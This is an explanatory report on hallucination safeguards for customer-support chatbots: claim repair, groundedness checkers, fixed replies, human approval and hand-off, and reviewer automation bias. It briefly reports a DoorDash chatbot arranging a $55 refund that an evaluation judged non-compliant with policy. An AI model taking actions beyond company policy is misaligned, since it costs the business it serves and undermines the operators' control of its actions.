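A trained detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. People had marked 740 of these as containing unsupported text and the other 176 as clean. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so these were not repaired. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50 were sent for repair.

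The first method deleted the claim. The second replaced the claim with the source text that overlapped with it most, and deleted it if the replacement failed a further check. The third had a smaller model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite introduced a new name, date or number, or still seemed unsupported, the third method fell back on replacement and then deletion.

One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while replacing or rewriting it kept the possible prison term and dropped the date.

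In another repair, the replacement method swapped a claim that a restaurant's ambiance was classy and casual for a source sentence describing the menu as "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was faithful to the source but had nothing to do with ambiance, and the study's measures still counted it as retained content. In customer service, the equivalent would be replacing an invented refund deadline with the real deadline for changing a flight.

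Three LLM judges then decided whether each answer still contained anything unsupported. The table shows the share of the 916 answers in which they found unsupported content.

| LLM judge | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
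| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

Rewriting lowered the share by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Deletion lowered it by 39.2, 26.1 and 4.3 points. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so it is fairly safe to conclude that deletion removes the most unsupported content and rewriting the least. How much any of the methods helps is almost unknown, because the judges misclassified most sound answers. Before any repair, Qwen classified only 25.6% of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean as clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

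Repair also changed 83.5% of those 176 clean answers. When the method was deletion, each edited answer lost an average of 2.7 claims. The human annotators may have overlooked some unsupported claims, but that is unlikely to explain most of the deletions, because the claim checker often flagged supported claims. Among the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human marks, only 40% were unsupported. The checker's confidence was also lower on question answering, the task closest to a customer chatbot, where it sent about half of all claims to repair.

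No person rated whether the repaired answers were still useful. Deletion would score well on a groundedness measure even if it removed a condition the customer needed, so a company that uses deletion should also measure completeness.

### Checking names and numbers

An invented deadline or fee often appears in an otherwise accurate sentence, so a check of the whole sentence may miss it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks names, numbers and noun phrases individually.

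For each item, their method finds the most relevant passage in the retrieved text and measures how closely the wording and meaning match and whether the numbers agree. The number score is the count of figures that appear in both texts divided by the count that appear in either, so "90 days" checked against "30 days" scores 0. The method combines the scores, using different weights for names, numbers and phrases, and subtracts a penalty for an outright contradiction.

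It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing punctuation or leaving out the strongest piece of evidence. If the support disappears after such a change, it may have come from a coincidental match. The researchers used the results to train a model that reproduces an answer and marks unsupported items as it goes.

The tests measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 50%.

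| Model trained as the detector | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA | Average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.1% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The gains over the best rival are consistent but modest, at two to three points. The approach should suit invented fees and dates well, but it is less obviously suited to wrong conclusions that use words from the source. When New York City's chatbot told employers they could take a portion of workers' tips, "employers", "workers" and "tips" were probably all in the city's text, and only the permission was invented. Leaving out the strongest evidence could also make a true rule look doubtful if the company states it only once, which may well be the case for a refund deadline.

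### What a checker does to 10,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers and 500 of them (5%) contain an unsupported claim. A checker catches 80% of these bad answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 good ones. It therefore blocks 400 bad answers and 475 good ones, so more than half of the answers it blocks are good. Customers receive the remaining 9,125 answers, of which 100 are bad (1.1%, down from 5% without the checker).

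In the symbols used earlier for LinkedIn's judge (h for the share of bad answers, s for the share of those caught, f for the share of good ones wrongly flagged), the share of delivered answers that are bad is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

A stricter threshold raises both s and f. The last two rows of the table use invented but plausible settings.

| Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Bad blocked | Good blocked | Bad delivered | Share of delivered answers that are bad |
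|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | No checker | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 400 | 475 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 15% | 450 | 1,425 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 30% | 475 | 2,850 | 25 | 0.4% |

The first setting blocks about 1.2 good answers for each bad one. Moving to the second setting blocks 19 more good answers for each additional bad one, and moving from the second to the third blocks 57 more. If a blocked answer is worth nothing to the customer, the second setting is better than the first only if the harm from a bad answer is at least 19 times the benefit of a good one. That might be true of advice about medicines or visas, but it is very unlikely to be true of opening hours.

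Real checkers show the same pattern. When Mulakkayala and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.10 to 0.90, the claim checker caught 146 more unsupported claims but also wrongly flagged 1,119 more sound ones. A specialised checker in *HalluGuard* (2025) caught 77.7% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth and correctly passed 90.7% of the sound content. If those rates applied to the 10,000 answers, it would block about 390 bad answers and 880 good ones, and 1.3% of the delivered answers would still be bad.

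As a chatbot gives fewer bad answers, a checker blocks more good answers for each bad one it catches. If only 1% of answers were bad, the checker in the example would block 80 bad answers and 495 good ones. At the rate of under 0.1% that Wang and colleagues reported for LinkedIn, it would block at most 8 bad answers and about 500 good ones.

For the same reason, a single accuracy figure reveals little about a checker. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a system that questions customers and routes them to the right help, and reports that its output check identified hallucinated content with over 95% accuracy. If 5% of the test answers were bad, a check that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. A company comparing products should ask for s and f separately, measured on its own documents.

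### What a groundedness check cannot catch

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) states that groundedness checks measure whether an answer is faithful to its source documents, not whether it is true. Even a perfect check would therefore pass an answer that accurately repeats an abolished refund rule still in the company's documents.

An answer can pass a groundedness check even if it is based on a valid page that doesn't apply to the customer. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of systems that interpret leases, separates three questions: whether a cited source exists in the collection; whether it applies to the tenant's jurisdiction, type of tenancy and legal issue; and whether it supports the claim. A groundedness check tests only the third. An accurate summary of Air Canada's page on refunds after a death would therefore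 pass, even if the customer had asked about the bereavement discount.

Omissions also get past these safeguards. Finding them requires a separate comparison of the answer with the question and the source. This is harder than checking a claim because most of any document is irrelevant to a particular customer, and a good answer leaves the irrelevant parts out.

In *K-FinHallu* (2026), human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers from a working financial chatbot as errors. Experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. The rest could include outdated documents, mishandled prompt attacks and answers that needed trimming. If the examined errors were typical, about 22% of all answers contained a hallucination, and about another 20% had a fault that a groundedness check isn't designed to find.

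### DoorDash's two-stage checker

The delivery company DoorDash published one of the few accounts of a checker in live use. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a RAG chatbot that helped thousands of delivery workers a day. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated checker but found it too slow and expensive, so it switched to two tests, with the cheaper one first.

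DoorDash checks its chatbot's replies with up to two tests. The first, which requires less computation, uses a sliding window to measure how similar each segment of the help article is to the reply. A reply that closely matches the article passes. Otherwise, a language model examines the reply, the article and the conversation, and decides whether the reply is grounded, coherent and within company policy. If the reply fails, the chatbot can try again or the worker can be transferred to a human agent. DoorDash reported that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%.

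The checker blocks a reply only if both stages flag it. If the checker alone produced the 90% reduction, each stage must have caught at least 90% of the hallucinations that reached it. That is hard for a similarity test, because a reply that changes "30 days" to "90 days" still closely resembles the article. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that a single threshold might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another. DoorDash did not report the starting hallucination rate, the sample size or how many good replies were blocked, so outsiders can't calculate how many errors remained or weigh the reduction against the good replies lost.

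DoorDash's newer account, *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026), describes a different remedy. Reviewers of early launches saw the chatbot misread data fields and suggest policies that didn't exist. The developers suspected that the prompt contained too many raw records, so they added a step that condensed these into a structured summary, and tried dozens of versions on simulated customers. An LLM judge, which they had adjusted until it agreed well enough with human labels, marked each conversation. Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90%. The authors write that the result carried over to live use, but they give no live rate.

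Gong and Bamba (2026) offer some evidence in *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* that the simulations are realistic. For questions about order status, 46% of 302 simulated conversations went to an employee, compared with 44% of 175 live ones. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by about ten points. Even if the transfer rates are similar, the chatbot may not invent things equally often in both settings.

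Their sample conversation shows why a company needs more than a hallucination check. A customer reported three missing cookies and a pulled pork order, and the chatbot arranged a $55 refund. The judge passed the conversation for "No Hallucination" but failed it for "Policy Compliant Action".

### Fixed replies for high-stakes topics

For some subjects, a company can have employees write and approve the replies beforehand. The language model identifies what the customer is asking, and the software sends the matching reply. The model can't invent a deadline because it doesn't write the text. This makes most sense for questions where the exact wording of the answer has legal or safety consequences, such as who qualifies for a refund or what to do after taking the wrong dose of a medicine.

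DoorDash's older support system led users through fixed decision trees. Warne and colleagues recall that it was relatively easy to test because developers could trace the effect of every change. Its main drawback was that the prepared paths could quickly resolve only a small subset of delivery workers' problems, which is why the company turned to language models. DoorDash hasn't published error rates for fixed and model-generated replies to the same questions, so its experience doesn't show how much safer the fixed replies were.

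With fixed replies, the risk is that the model chooses the wrong one. If it misidentifies 5% of 1,000 questions, 50 customers receive approved text about something else, and a groundedness check would pass it. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports tests of this kind of classification, based on around 3,000 transcripts. Five language models classified customers' problems 20% to 31% more accurately than an older telephone menu system. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the models were still wrong. The study also suggests that a person may need to confirm the classification in emotionally complicated cases.

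The chatbot can reduce such mistakes by asking a clarifying question, and replies can include the conditions that apply. An approved answer about bereavement fares might begin by saying that the airline doesn't accept claims after travel, so that even customers who ask a vaguer question learn of the exclusion. Where a topic needs more variety than fixed replies allow, one compromise is to have the model copy the critical sentence word for word from the policy, although it still has to pick the right one.

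Approved replies can also go out of date. The reply that misled Jake Moffatt may have been one that employees wrote in advance, and a fixed reply that is wrong goes to every customer who asks the question it answers. But the company can correct it in one place and, if it keeps records of the chats, find everyone who received it. Each approved reply therefore needs a named owner and a link to the policy behind it, so that a change to the policy prompts a review.

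## Tests of human review and hand-off

Automatic safeguards let some errors through, so many companies also have employees approve each draft, take over difficult conversations, review a sample afterwards, or add missing answers to the documents. Only approval and hand-off can stop an error before the customer sees it.

### Four ways to involve people

When an employee must approve each answer, the chatbot puts its draft in a queue beside the customer's question. The employee reads both, opens the retrieved passages if something looks doubtful, and sends, edits or rejects the draft. This can stop any kind of error, including an omission or the use of an abolished rule, but only if the employee notices it.

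With hand-off, software checks each conversation for triggers, such as a failed groundedness check or a request for a person. If it finds one, it holds back the draft reply and passes the conversation to a team, where an employee answers. All other replies go straight to customers. A request for a person can come too late, after the customer has read a false reply.

With later review, the chatbot answers everyone, and staff then check a random sample of its conversations against the documents and trace the cause of each error. This comes too late for the customers in the sample, though the company can send them corrections. It can protect later customers, and it lets the company estimate the chatbot's error rate.

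In document repair, software logs the questions the chatbot declined and groups similar ones. A writer checks whether the documents contain the answer. If they do, the search needs fixing. Otherwise, the writer adds the rule, or a sentence stating that the company doesn't offer what the customer asked about, and asks the chatbot the question again.

The log leaves out every question for which the chatbot made up an answer. If the chatbot declines half of the questions it can't answer, and each reply is independent, at least one of five customers asking the same question will get a refusal 97% of the time. But replies may not be independent. New York City's chatbot gave the same wrong answer to all ten journalists who asked it the same question about housing vouchers.

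| Design | Errors it can stop before the customer sees them | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Any that the employee notices | Any that the employee overlooks |
| Hand-off | Those that fire a trigger before the reply goes out | Confident, plausible errors that fire no trigger |
| Later review | None on first occurrence, some repeats | Rare errors that the sample misses |
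| Document repair | None on first occurrence, some repeats | Inventions, which never enter the log |

### What 10,000 conversations a day would cost

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gives one answer in each. Approving every answer at one minute each takes 167 hours of work. Handing off 15% of the conversations at six minutes each takes 150 hours. If a is the approval time, h the hand-off rate and t the time per hand-off, the two designs cost the same when

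a = h × t

Here h × t is 0.9 minutes, so approval saves staff time if it takes less than 54 seconds or if the chatbot hands off more than about 17% of conversations.

| Figure changed | Approval, hours a day | Hand-off, hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 150 |
| Approval takes 7 seconds | 19 | 150 |
| Approval takes 3 minutes | 500 | 150 |
| Three answers per conversation, each approved | 500 | 150 |
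| 25% of conversations handed off | 167 | 250 |
| Each hand-off takes 4.7 minutes | 167 | 119 |
| Each hand-off takes 7.8 minutes | 167 | 194 |

The seven-second figure comes from Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, where customers talk to a chatbot first and can then reach an employee. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that employees took an average of six to eight seconds to decide whether to use an AI suggestion. The suggestions were short, but this is hardly enough time to open a policy page.

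Evidence from medicine suggests that careful review takes much longer. Researchers quoted by TechTarget estimated that reviewing an AI draft increased the time health workers spent on a message by 135%. A study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. If a company budgets one minute per approval, its reviewers may therefore skim the drafts or fall behind.

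Six minutes per hand-off is plausible but uncertain. The average Taobao chat with an employee lasted 7.8 minutes, and the employee was active in it for 4.7 of them. Employees handled about 2.7 chats at once. Dividing the full length by 2.7 gives 2.9 minutes of staff time per chat, which would cut the staff time for hand-offs to 72 hours. Repeat contacts would add time, since 38% of these chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days.

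Daily totals also don't show how long customers wait. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 10,000 approvals would keep seven people busy at all times, and any surge in questions would delay every customer. With hand-off, only customers whose conversations trigger it have to wait.

The other two designs take much less staff time. Reviewing 300 conversations a day at three minutes each takes 15 hours, and repairing 20 gaps in the documents at half an hour each takes 10. Adding both to hand-off would increase staff time by about a sixth.

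### Support workers who receive AI suggestions

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond provide the best-known evidence that support workers and AI work well together. The company they studied gave workers its drafting tool in stages, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the researchers could compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The tool raised workers' hourly output by 15%. If it did the same for handed-off conversations, the 150 hours in the example would fall to 130.

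Newer and less-skilled workers gained the most. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), which describes an early version of the study, the tool did little for the most skilled and experienced workers. Staff turnover also fell. But Ni and colleagues note that average customer satisfaction and resolution rates hardly changed, so the main gain was in speed.

Ni and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 5,940 first-year Taobao support workers. For four weeks in early 2024, about half saw a suggested diagnosis and solution, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore. Access to the suggestions cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change.

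These averages combine gains for some workers with losses for others. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth, whose repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. The best workers who used the tool seem to have switched between chats more, which left customers waiting longer for replies. AI drafts may therefore not benefit a company's most capable staff.

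Neither study counted false statements that reached customers, though the Taobao data contain one indirect clue. Workers used a suggestion in 22.8% of chats when its diagnosis matched the category they recorded at the end, and in 19.1% when it did not. They sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. The researchers inferred each suggested diagnosis from keywords, so some mismatches were probably not errors. Even so, the 3.7-point gap is weak evidence that workers filtered out wrong suggestions.

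### Reviewers who miss planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained known factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor addressed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the AI drafts trustworthy.

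Doctors missed most factual errors and most omissions in Biro and colleagues' simulation. They caught the two at about the same rate, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can check a fabrication against a record but can find an omission only by redoing the work, so one might expect doctors to do worse on omissions. Perhaps the doctors in the simulation did as well on omissions because they already knew what a good reply should include.

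Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a clear demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

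| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced group on many scans. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. When the AI advice was wrong, their diagnoses were less accurate than those they made unaided. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

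A newer paper, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers concluded that supervising doctors usually identify hallucinations, and that doctor and system together made fewer errors. But the 6.5% could leave out hallucinations that the cardiologists overlooked. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the researchers knew about every error in advance.

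Expert review also fails outside experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions an appeal involving invented court cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court had caught. The trial court's order relied on them.

### How far medical drafts resemble support replies

Doctors answering portal messages and support agents answering customers both review fluent drafts under pressure to clear a queue, and both have to decide whether to look something up. But the figures from medicine may not carry over to customer service, because some differences between the two settings would raise them and others would lower them.

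Support workers may catch errors more easily than doctors, because they can check whether a refund window is 30 or 90 days on one short policy page, whereas a doctor may have to read a patient's history. But support workers often have less training, and new ones may not know the rule. Errors were also unusually common in the doctors' simulation, at 4 drafts in 18. If only one support draft in 50 is wrong, employees may stop checking after long runs of good drafts.

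*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. The low rate of use doesn't show whether staff rejected the drafts that were wrong.

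If 500 of the 10,000 answers were wrong and support workers caught a third of them, as the doctors did, they would stop about 167 and let 333 through. Approval would take 167 hours a day, or about an hour of work for each error stopped.

Whether an hour is worth paying depends on the harm. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Checking pays only if the share of drafts that are wrong exceeds

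q† = κ / (c − R)

where c is the cost, in minutes, of an error that reaches the customer, and R is the cost of fixing it in the draft. If a one-minute check finds a third of the errors, κ is about 2.5 minutes. When a delivered error costs an hour more than a corrected draft, checking pays only if more than about 4% of drafts are wrong. When it costs ten hours more, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

To show that its error rate is below 0.4%, a company would need auditors to check about 730 drafts and find no errors. This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only a third and find none in 730 drafts, the company could rule out only rates above about 1.2%.

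### Helping reviewers find errors

Highlighting doubtful content can help a good deal when the highlights are right. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3 in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to pick the car with more cargo space for its length. In the last of three tasks, the model's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. Without highlighting, 26% of participants chose correctly. The share was 53% with unlikely figures in red, and 58% with likely figures also in green. Many participants responded to the red figures by searching again.

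This was close to a best case, because the researchers had arranged for the model to be right and confident in the earlier tasks, and wrong but unsure in the last one. Highlighting might reassure the reviewer if it left a confident fabrication unmarked or marked it green. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants who saw uncertain text highlighted became more confident in their wrong decisions on questions from the American law-school admission test. A disclaimer worked better on this measure, because confidence rose less when participants relied on bad advice than when they relied on good advice.

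Explanations are no more dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI system's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In a support reply, showing the exact source passage beside each claim may be more useful because it makes checking quicker. In Lijo's model, fewer errors get through when checking takes less effort, while a better chatbot mostly saves the reviewer time until it is good enough not to need checking.

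Reviewers also need to know how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond differently, but a company could easily tell its reviewers the measured error rate and occasionally slip known errors into the queue to see how many they catch.

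None of this helps much with omissions, because an omission leaves no text to highlight. Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges often miss omissions too. They gave pairs of medical notes, one sound and one flawed, to eight kinds of judge. The judges ranked the sound note higher in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%).

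The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Support teams could similarly give reviewers a short list of conditions to check for each topic, such as whether the reply says that claims after travel don't qualify.

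### What should trigger a hand-off

A good hand-off trigger fires much more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a company handed off 15% of conversations at random, 5% of those would contain a wrong answer, as in all conversations, and the hand-offs would stop 75 of the 500 wrong answers. To stop 167 with the same number of hand-offs, as approval does in the example, the company would need a trigger that picks conversations about 2.2 times as likely as average to contain a wrong answer.

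Many companies could start with the model's stated confidence, since it is easy to get. Suppose the chatbot hands off any answer it rates below 70%. If it invents a 90-day refund window and rates that answer at 95%, the answer won't be handed off. The rating may be high because the rule resembles many real refund rules, which is also why the model produced it. The rating adds no new evidence about this company.

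The main objection to relying on a model's stated confidence in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) is that models are overconfident. Stated confidence still has some use, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues improved models' scores by applying a threshold to it. But it may be least useful for private facts. In Chen, Hua and Xiao's test with invented news events, methods based on the model's own answer did barely better than chance.

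A groundedness check can catch a confident invention because it compares the answer with the documents. A checker as accurate as HalluGuard would flag about 1,270 of the 10,000 answers, and 390 of those flagged (31%) would be wrong. Handing off all the flagged answers would take 127 hours. On these figures, a checker followed by hand-off stops more than twice as many errors as approval does, in less time. The comparison assumes that the checker does as well on the company's documents as on a public test set, and that employees then answer correctly. It covers only unsupported claims.

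A topic trigger hands off a conversation based on the subject of the question, regardless of how good the draft answer is. It suits topics where errors would be serious or unusually common, as they may be for tax questions put to GOV.UK Chat. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 conversations concern refunds and 12% of the draft answers to them are wrong. Handing them all off would take 50 hours and stop 60 errors. That is fewer errors per hour than the checker stops, but it would also cover omissions and outdated rules. The main weakness is that the topic can be hard to recognise, because a customer may mention a refund only in passing.

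Customers ask for a person when they are dissatisfied or worried, which doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong. They may ask for an employee after a correct but unwelcome refusal, or leave happy after a false promise. The option is still worth having, and a single step, such as pressing 0, would be one way to provide it under New York City's proposed rule. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog about chatbot failures, the rule would also require businesses to count customers who had already used the automated system within the previous 72 hours. A customer's quick return could also trigger a hand-off, although only after the first answer has failed.

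| Trigger | What it responds to | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated confidence | The model's own doubt | Confident fabrications |
| Failed groundedness check | A claim that the passages don't back | Outdated pages and omissions |
| Topic | High stakes or a history of errors | Errors on every other topic |
| Customer request or quick return | Dissatisfaction or an unsolved problem | False answers that the customer believes |

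Every trigger misses some failures, so a company also needs to review some of the conversations that set off no trigger. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows how much this can add in a different setting. It simulates checks on American food-benefit payments and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. When AI flagged 100% of those errors, only 21 reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review helped more than improving the flags because it also found errors of a type that AI could not detect. Staff in the simulation could still correct the errors they found, whereas a chatbot's customer has already read the answer by the time someone reviews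 it.

A hand-off also has to reach someone who can solve the problem. LinkedIn's improved system still sent about three in ten hand-offs to the wrong team. Jake Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee but learned nothing more about the rule. An employee who can see the chatbot's earlier answers and checks them before continuing is more likely to correct a false one.

### Whether customers can act as the check

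Some companies link to sources or warn that answers may be wrong, which leaves checking to the customer. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, 90 people compared cars using ordinary web search or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because it reported the figure with the rear seats up. On that task, 93% of the people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the tool.

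Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched for it again, although it was oddly small for such a large vehicle. Of the 30 people who asked the tool only one question, 23 received a wrong answer and chose wrongly, and the other 7 received a right answer and chose correctly. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable, so the AI users seem not to have noticed the errors. The study used an early model, but people would probably have even less reason to check a more fluent model that makes fewer errors.

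Other experiments measure how people react to errors. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises one that Abbas, Junaid and Smerat published in August 2026. In it, 590 consumers from 15 European countries each read a scenario in which an AI shopping assistant gave either accurate or hallucinated advice. Those in the hallucination group reported feeling much more strongly that the service had failed their expectations, with an average score of 4.48 against 2.18 in the accurate group.

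This shows that wrong advice can annoy people. The researchers measured responses to a written scenario and didn't test whether people could find errors, so the result doesn't show that customers would spot wrong advice in a real shop. A notice intended to make the system more transparent did not significantly soften the reaction. The participants volunteered online and stated what they intended to do, so their behaviour with real purchases might differ.

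Even people who know about an error may not act on it. In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) showed 1,004 Spanish university students a ChatGPT plan for a trip to Barcelona. About half also read a note pointing out that one restaurant didn't exist, that two sights were not close together and that the suggested route was inadvisable. These students rated the plan's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among the others. But the note had no significant direct effect on their intention to follow the plan, and lowered it only indirectly, by reducing trust.

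Consequences had a larger effect. In a second experiment with 241 students, those who read that a friend's trip had gone well rated their intention to follow the plan at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.3 among those who read that it had gone badly. A customer who acts on a false refund rule may see no bad outcome until the company rejects the claim.

People may also act on AI text more readily than on the material behind it. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, versus 52.3% for those who read the original reviews. The stakes were low, and summaries can persuade by leaving out reservations as well as by inventing facts.

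Customers are best at catching errors about their own orders and accounts. Someone who ordered a blue coat will notice if the chatbot describes it as red, and someone who paid yesterday will object if told the bill is overdue. They are much less likely to notice a wrong refund deadline, and a link to the policy page helps only if they open it and the page is current. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal wrong order details than false policy answers.
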